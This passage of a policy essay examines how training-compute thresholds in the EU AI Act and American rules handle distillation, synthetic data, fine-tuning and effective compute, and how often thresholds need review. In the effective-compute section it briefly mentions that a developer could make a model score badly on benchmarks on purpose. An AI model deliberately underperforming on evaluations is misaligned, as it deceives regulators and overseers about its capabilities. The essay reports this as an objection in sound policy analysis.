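If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. For Microsoft's phi-4, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, this could matter a good deal. Suppose again that the generator had 100 billion active parameters and wrote four answers for each one Microsoft kept. Writing them would take

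4 × 2 × 100 billion × 580 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

and the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 55% more than the student's training alone. If Microsoft had published the synthetic text, the count would go back to 8.4 × 10^23, even though phi-4 would be exactly the same model. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is reasonable, but it means that one developer's published dataset lowers the legal count for everyone who uses it.

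A developer that buys answers from a closed model may not be able to do this calculation, because it doesn't know that model's size. Similarly, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that a developer can count compute from chip use only for hardware it controls, not for a model that someone else runs. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

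Providers may estimate their compute from hardware or from the model's architecture, with a 30% margin of error. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, and its estimate would still be acceptable. This error is small compared with the disagreement over how fast compute requirements fall.

None of these rules would give a regulator an estimate of the compute needed to reproduce a model's capability independently. Two developers can report the same total compute even if one trained only on old human-written text and the other on a huge public collection of AI-written answers. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would also need to know where the training data came from.

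### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The European Commission applies a different test to a company that modifies another developer's model. It normally treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

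Distillation can use far less compute than this threshold, as it did for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Alibaba pretrained the base model with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 500 times less, but still made the base model good at contest mathematics. The compute used to generate R1's answers wouldn't count towards the threshold, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

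The one-third figure is only an indication. The Commission could still decide that a modification that uses less compute matters if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission also says that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and that it may change its approach. A regulator that relies on compute alone would miss cases in which a small amount of fine-tuning gives a model much of a stronger model's ability.

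### The American rules

California includes fine-tuning in the count for its 10^26 FLOP threshold, but fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers adds very little compute. Unless the state also counts the compute used to train the stronger model or generate its answers, its method gives the assisted figure, meaning the compute needed with that model's help. The state reassesses the threshold every year and could use each review to measure how much less compute a given capability now takes.

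Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same number. It required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, but Heim and Koessler note that it did not specify how. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

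Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons. There is no timetable, and no method for measuring the improvements. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since better chips make operations cheaper but don't change how many operations a capability requires.

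### Reasons to lower a threshold, and to raise it

As training methods become more efficient, lowering the compute threshold keeps a dangerous capability covered, but it also brings startups and universities into scope and gives the regulator more models to review. Heim and Koessler call this a possible regulatory dilemma.

They argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If society gets better at defending itself, or AI helps defenders more than attackers, a given capability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. This seems right as a general warning, but the limit isn't strict because, as they also note, malicious actors could become more numerous and more able to use AI. Less capable models might then become dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

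Mistakes matter more if the threshold decides who needs permission to train a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for the United States, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning a run above a large amount of compute would need authorization before training and would have to pass agreed tests before release. One argument for the plan is that it would regulate few models, because dangerous capabilities take large investments. At the time, the best models cost over $100 million to train.

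That argument gets weaker as a capability gets cheaper to reproduce. A run of 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it takes to match GPT-4's score with help from other models, costs about $140,000 in chip time. Many companies could afford such a run, but most of them could not afford an approval process designed for aircraft manufacturers. The proposal does list the weakness of compute as a filter and the burden on American companies among its five main challenges, and it recommends research on better filters.

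Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, instead of trying to track a fixed capability. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can examine each of these models properly. They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run.

Their advice may already be out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP unless the EU's broader counting rules raised their totals above it. An automatic rule could also miss frontier models, because one developer's huge, inefficient training run could raise the threshold for everyone else.

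Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local companies. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

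The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the training compute threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act Service Desk marks the passages that changed, and it marks none in Article 51.

### Effective compute as a legal test

A regulator could avoid having to keep revising its compute threshold by setting it in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date). The threshold could then stay the same while the multiplier changed.

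Heim and Koessler find effective compute promising but recommend against using it in regulation for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it. Before training, a developer can only forecast how well the model will perform. An outside check might require details of the training method that the developer keeps secret. If the measure relies on benchmarks, a developer could also make its model score badly on purpose. Heim and Koessler think effective compute currently works best inside companies, which have the data to calculate it.

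Most of these objections are about calculating effective compute for every new model, which a regulator doesn't have to do to revise an ordinary threshold. It could estimate the efficiency gain once or twice a year from existing models, change the number in the law, and let developers keep counting operations. The regulator would still have to choose a measure of performance and get reliable data, but developers wouldn't need to predict how good a model will be before training it.

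### What an official estimate would have to specify

Two agencies could both estimate the compute needed to match GPT-4 and get answers a hundred times apart without either making a mistake. To be useful in law, an estimate would have to settle at least these points in advance:

| Point to settle | A possible choice for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Reference model | The version of March 2023, including its fine-tuning |
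| Yardstick | A fixed set of tests, some of them secret, with a limit on answer length |
| What counts | The final run plus private synthetic data, as in the EU, with a separate figure for independent reproduction |
| Source of compute figures | Developers' confidential records, checked against a public training run |
| Uncertainty | A range that includes the results of other reasonable methods |
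| Frequency | Twice a year |

The exact version matters because OpenAI changed GPT-4 after its release. The regulator would also need access to that version, or at least to its answers to a large set of questions, for as long as it used the model as a reference. A regulator following the Commission's interpretation would need a newer reference each time, such as the weakest model it still considers among the most advanced. It should also keep testing the older references, or it couldn't tell a change in efficiency from a change of reference.

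The estimate should count the same compute as the law. If an agency measured only the student's training, it would record phi-4 at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while the EU's method might give 1.3 × 10^24. An agency that used the first figure in place of the second would set its threshold about a third too low. The independent figure needs a separate training run with controlled data.

The Commission has better access to compute figures than outside researchers, but its access is weaker for the most efficient models, where the figures matter most. Providers must notify it of the compute used to train models that reach 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures and with an explanation of the method. The models that match GPT-4 with the least compute are far below that threshold. The EU's AI Office can request technical documentation for smaller models, but providers don't have to supply it for models under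 a free and open-source license. The Commission would therefore have to rely on voluntary disclosure for some of the most efficient models.

Where the regulator should put the threshold depends on its priorities as well as the estimated range. To miss as few capable models as possible, it should start from the low end. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements in post-training. To keep the number of regulated companies small, the regulator could choose a higher number, and the estimate would still show which capabilities it had decided not to cover.

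How often a threshold should be reviewed depends on how fast compute requirements fall. If they fall tenfold a year, a threshold that was right at one annual review is ten times too high just before the next. With a review every six months, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the threshold is about 3.2 times too high just before the next one. At the slower rate from the GPT-2 reproductions, 1.7-fold a year, an annual review would be enough.

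The Joint Research Centre, in cooperation with the AI Office, managed a group of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. One report in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining existing benchmarks into a small number of capability scores, using a statistical method that finds the main ways in which models' results differ. These scores could serve as the measure of capability, although the report proposes them for identifying the most advanced models, not for measuring the compute needed to match an older one.

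Erben and colleagues come closer by asking whether the authorities could set aside resources for ablation studies, which remove or replace one training method at a time to measure its contribution. They call gathering such evidence prohibitively expensive. That may be true at the frontier, but a pair of runs at 10^23 FLOP would cost less than $300,000 in chip time, and a full public attempt at GPT-4's level perhaps $10 million to $28 million. No official body seems to have paid for either, or to have published its own estimate of what it now takes to match GPT-4.
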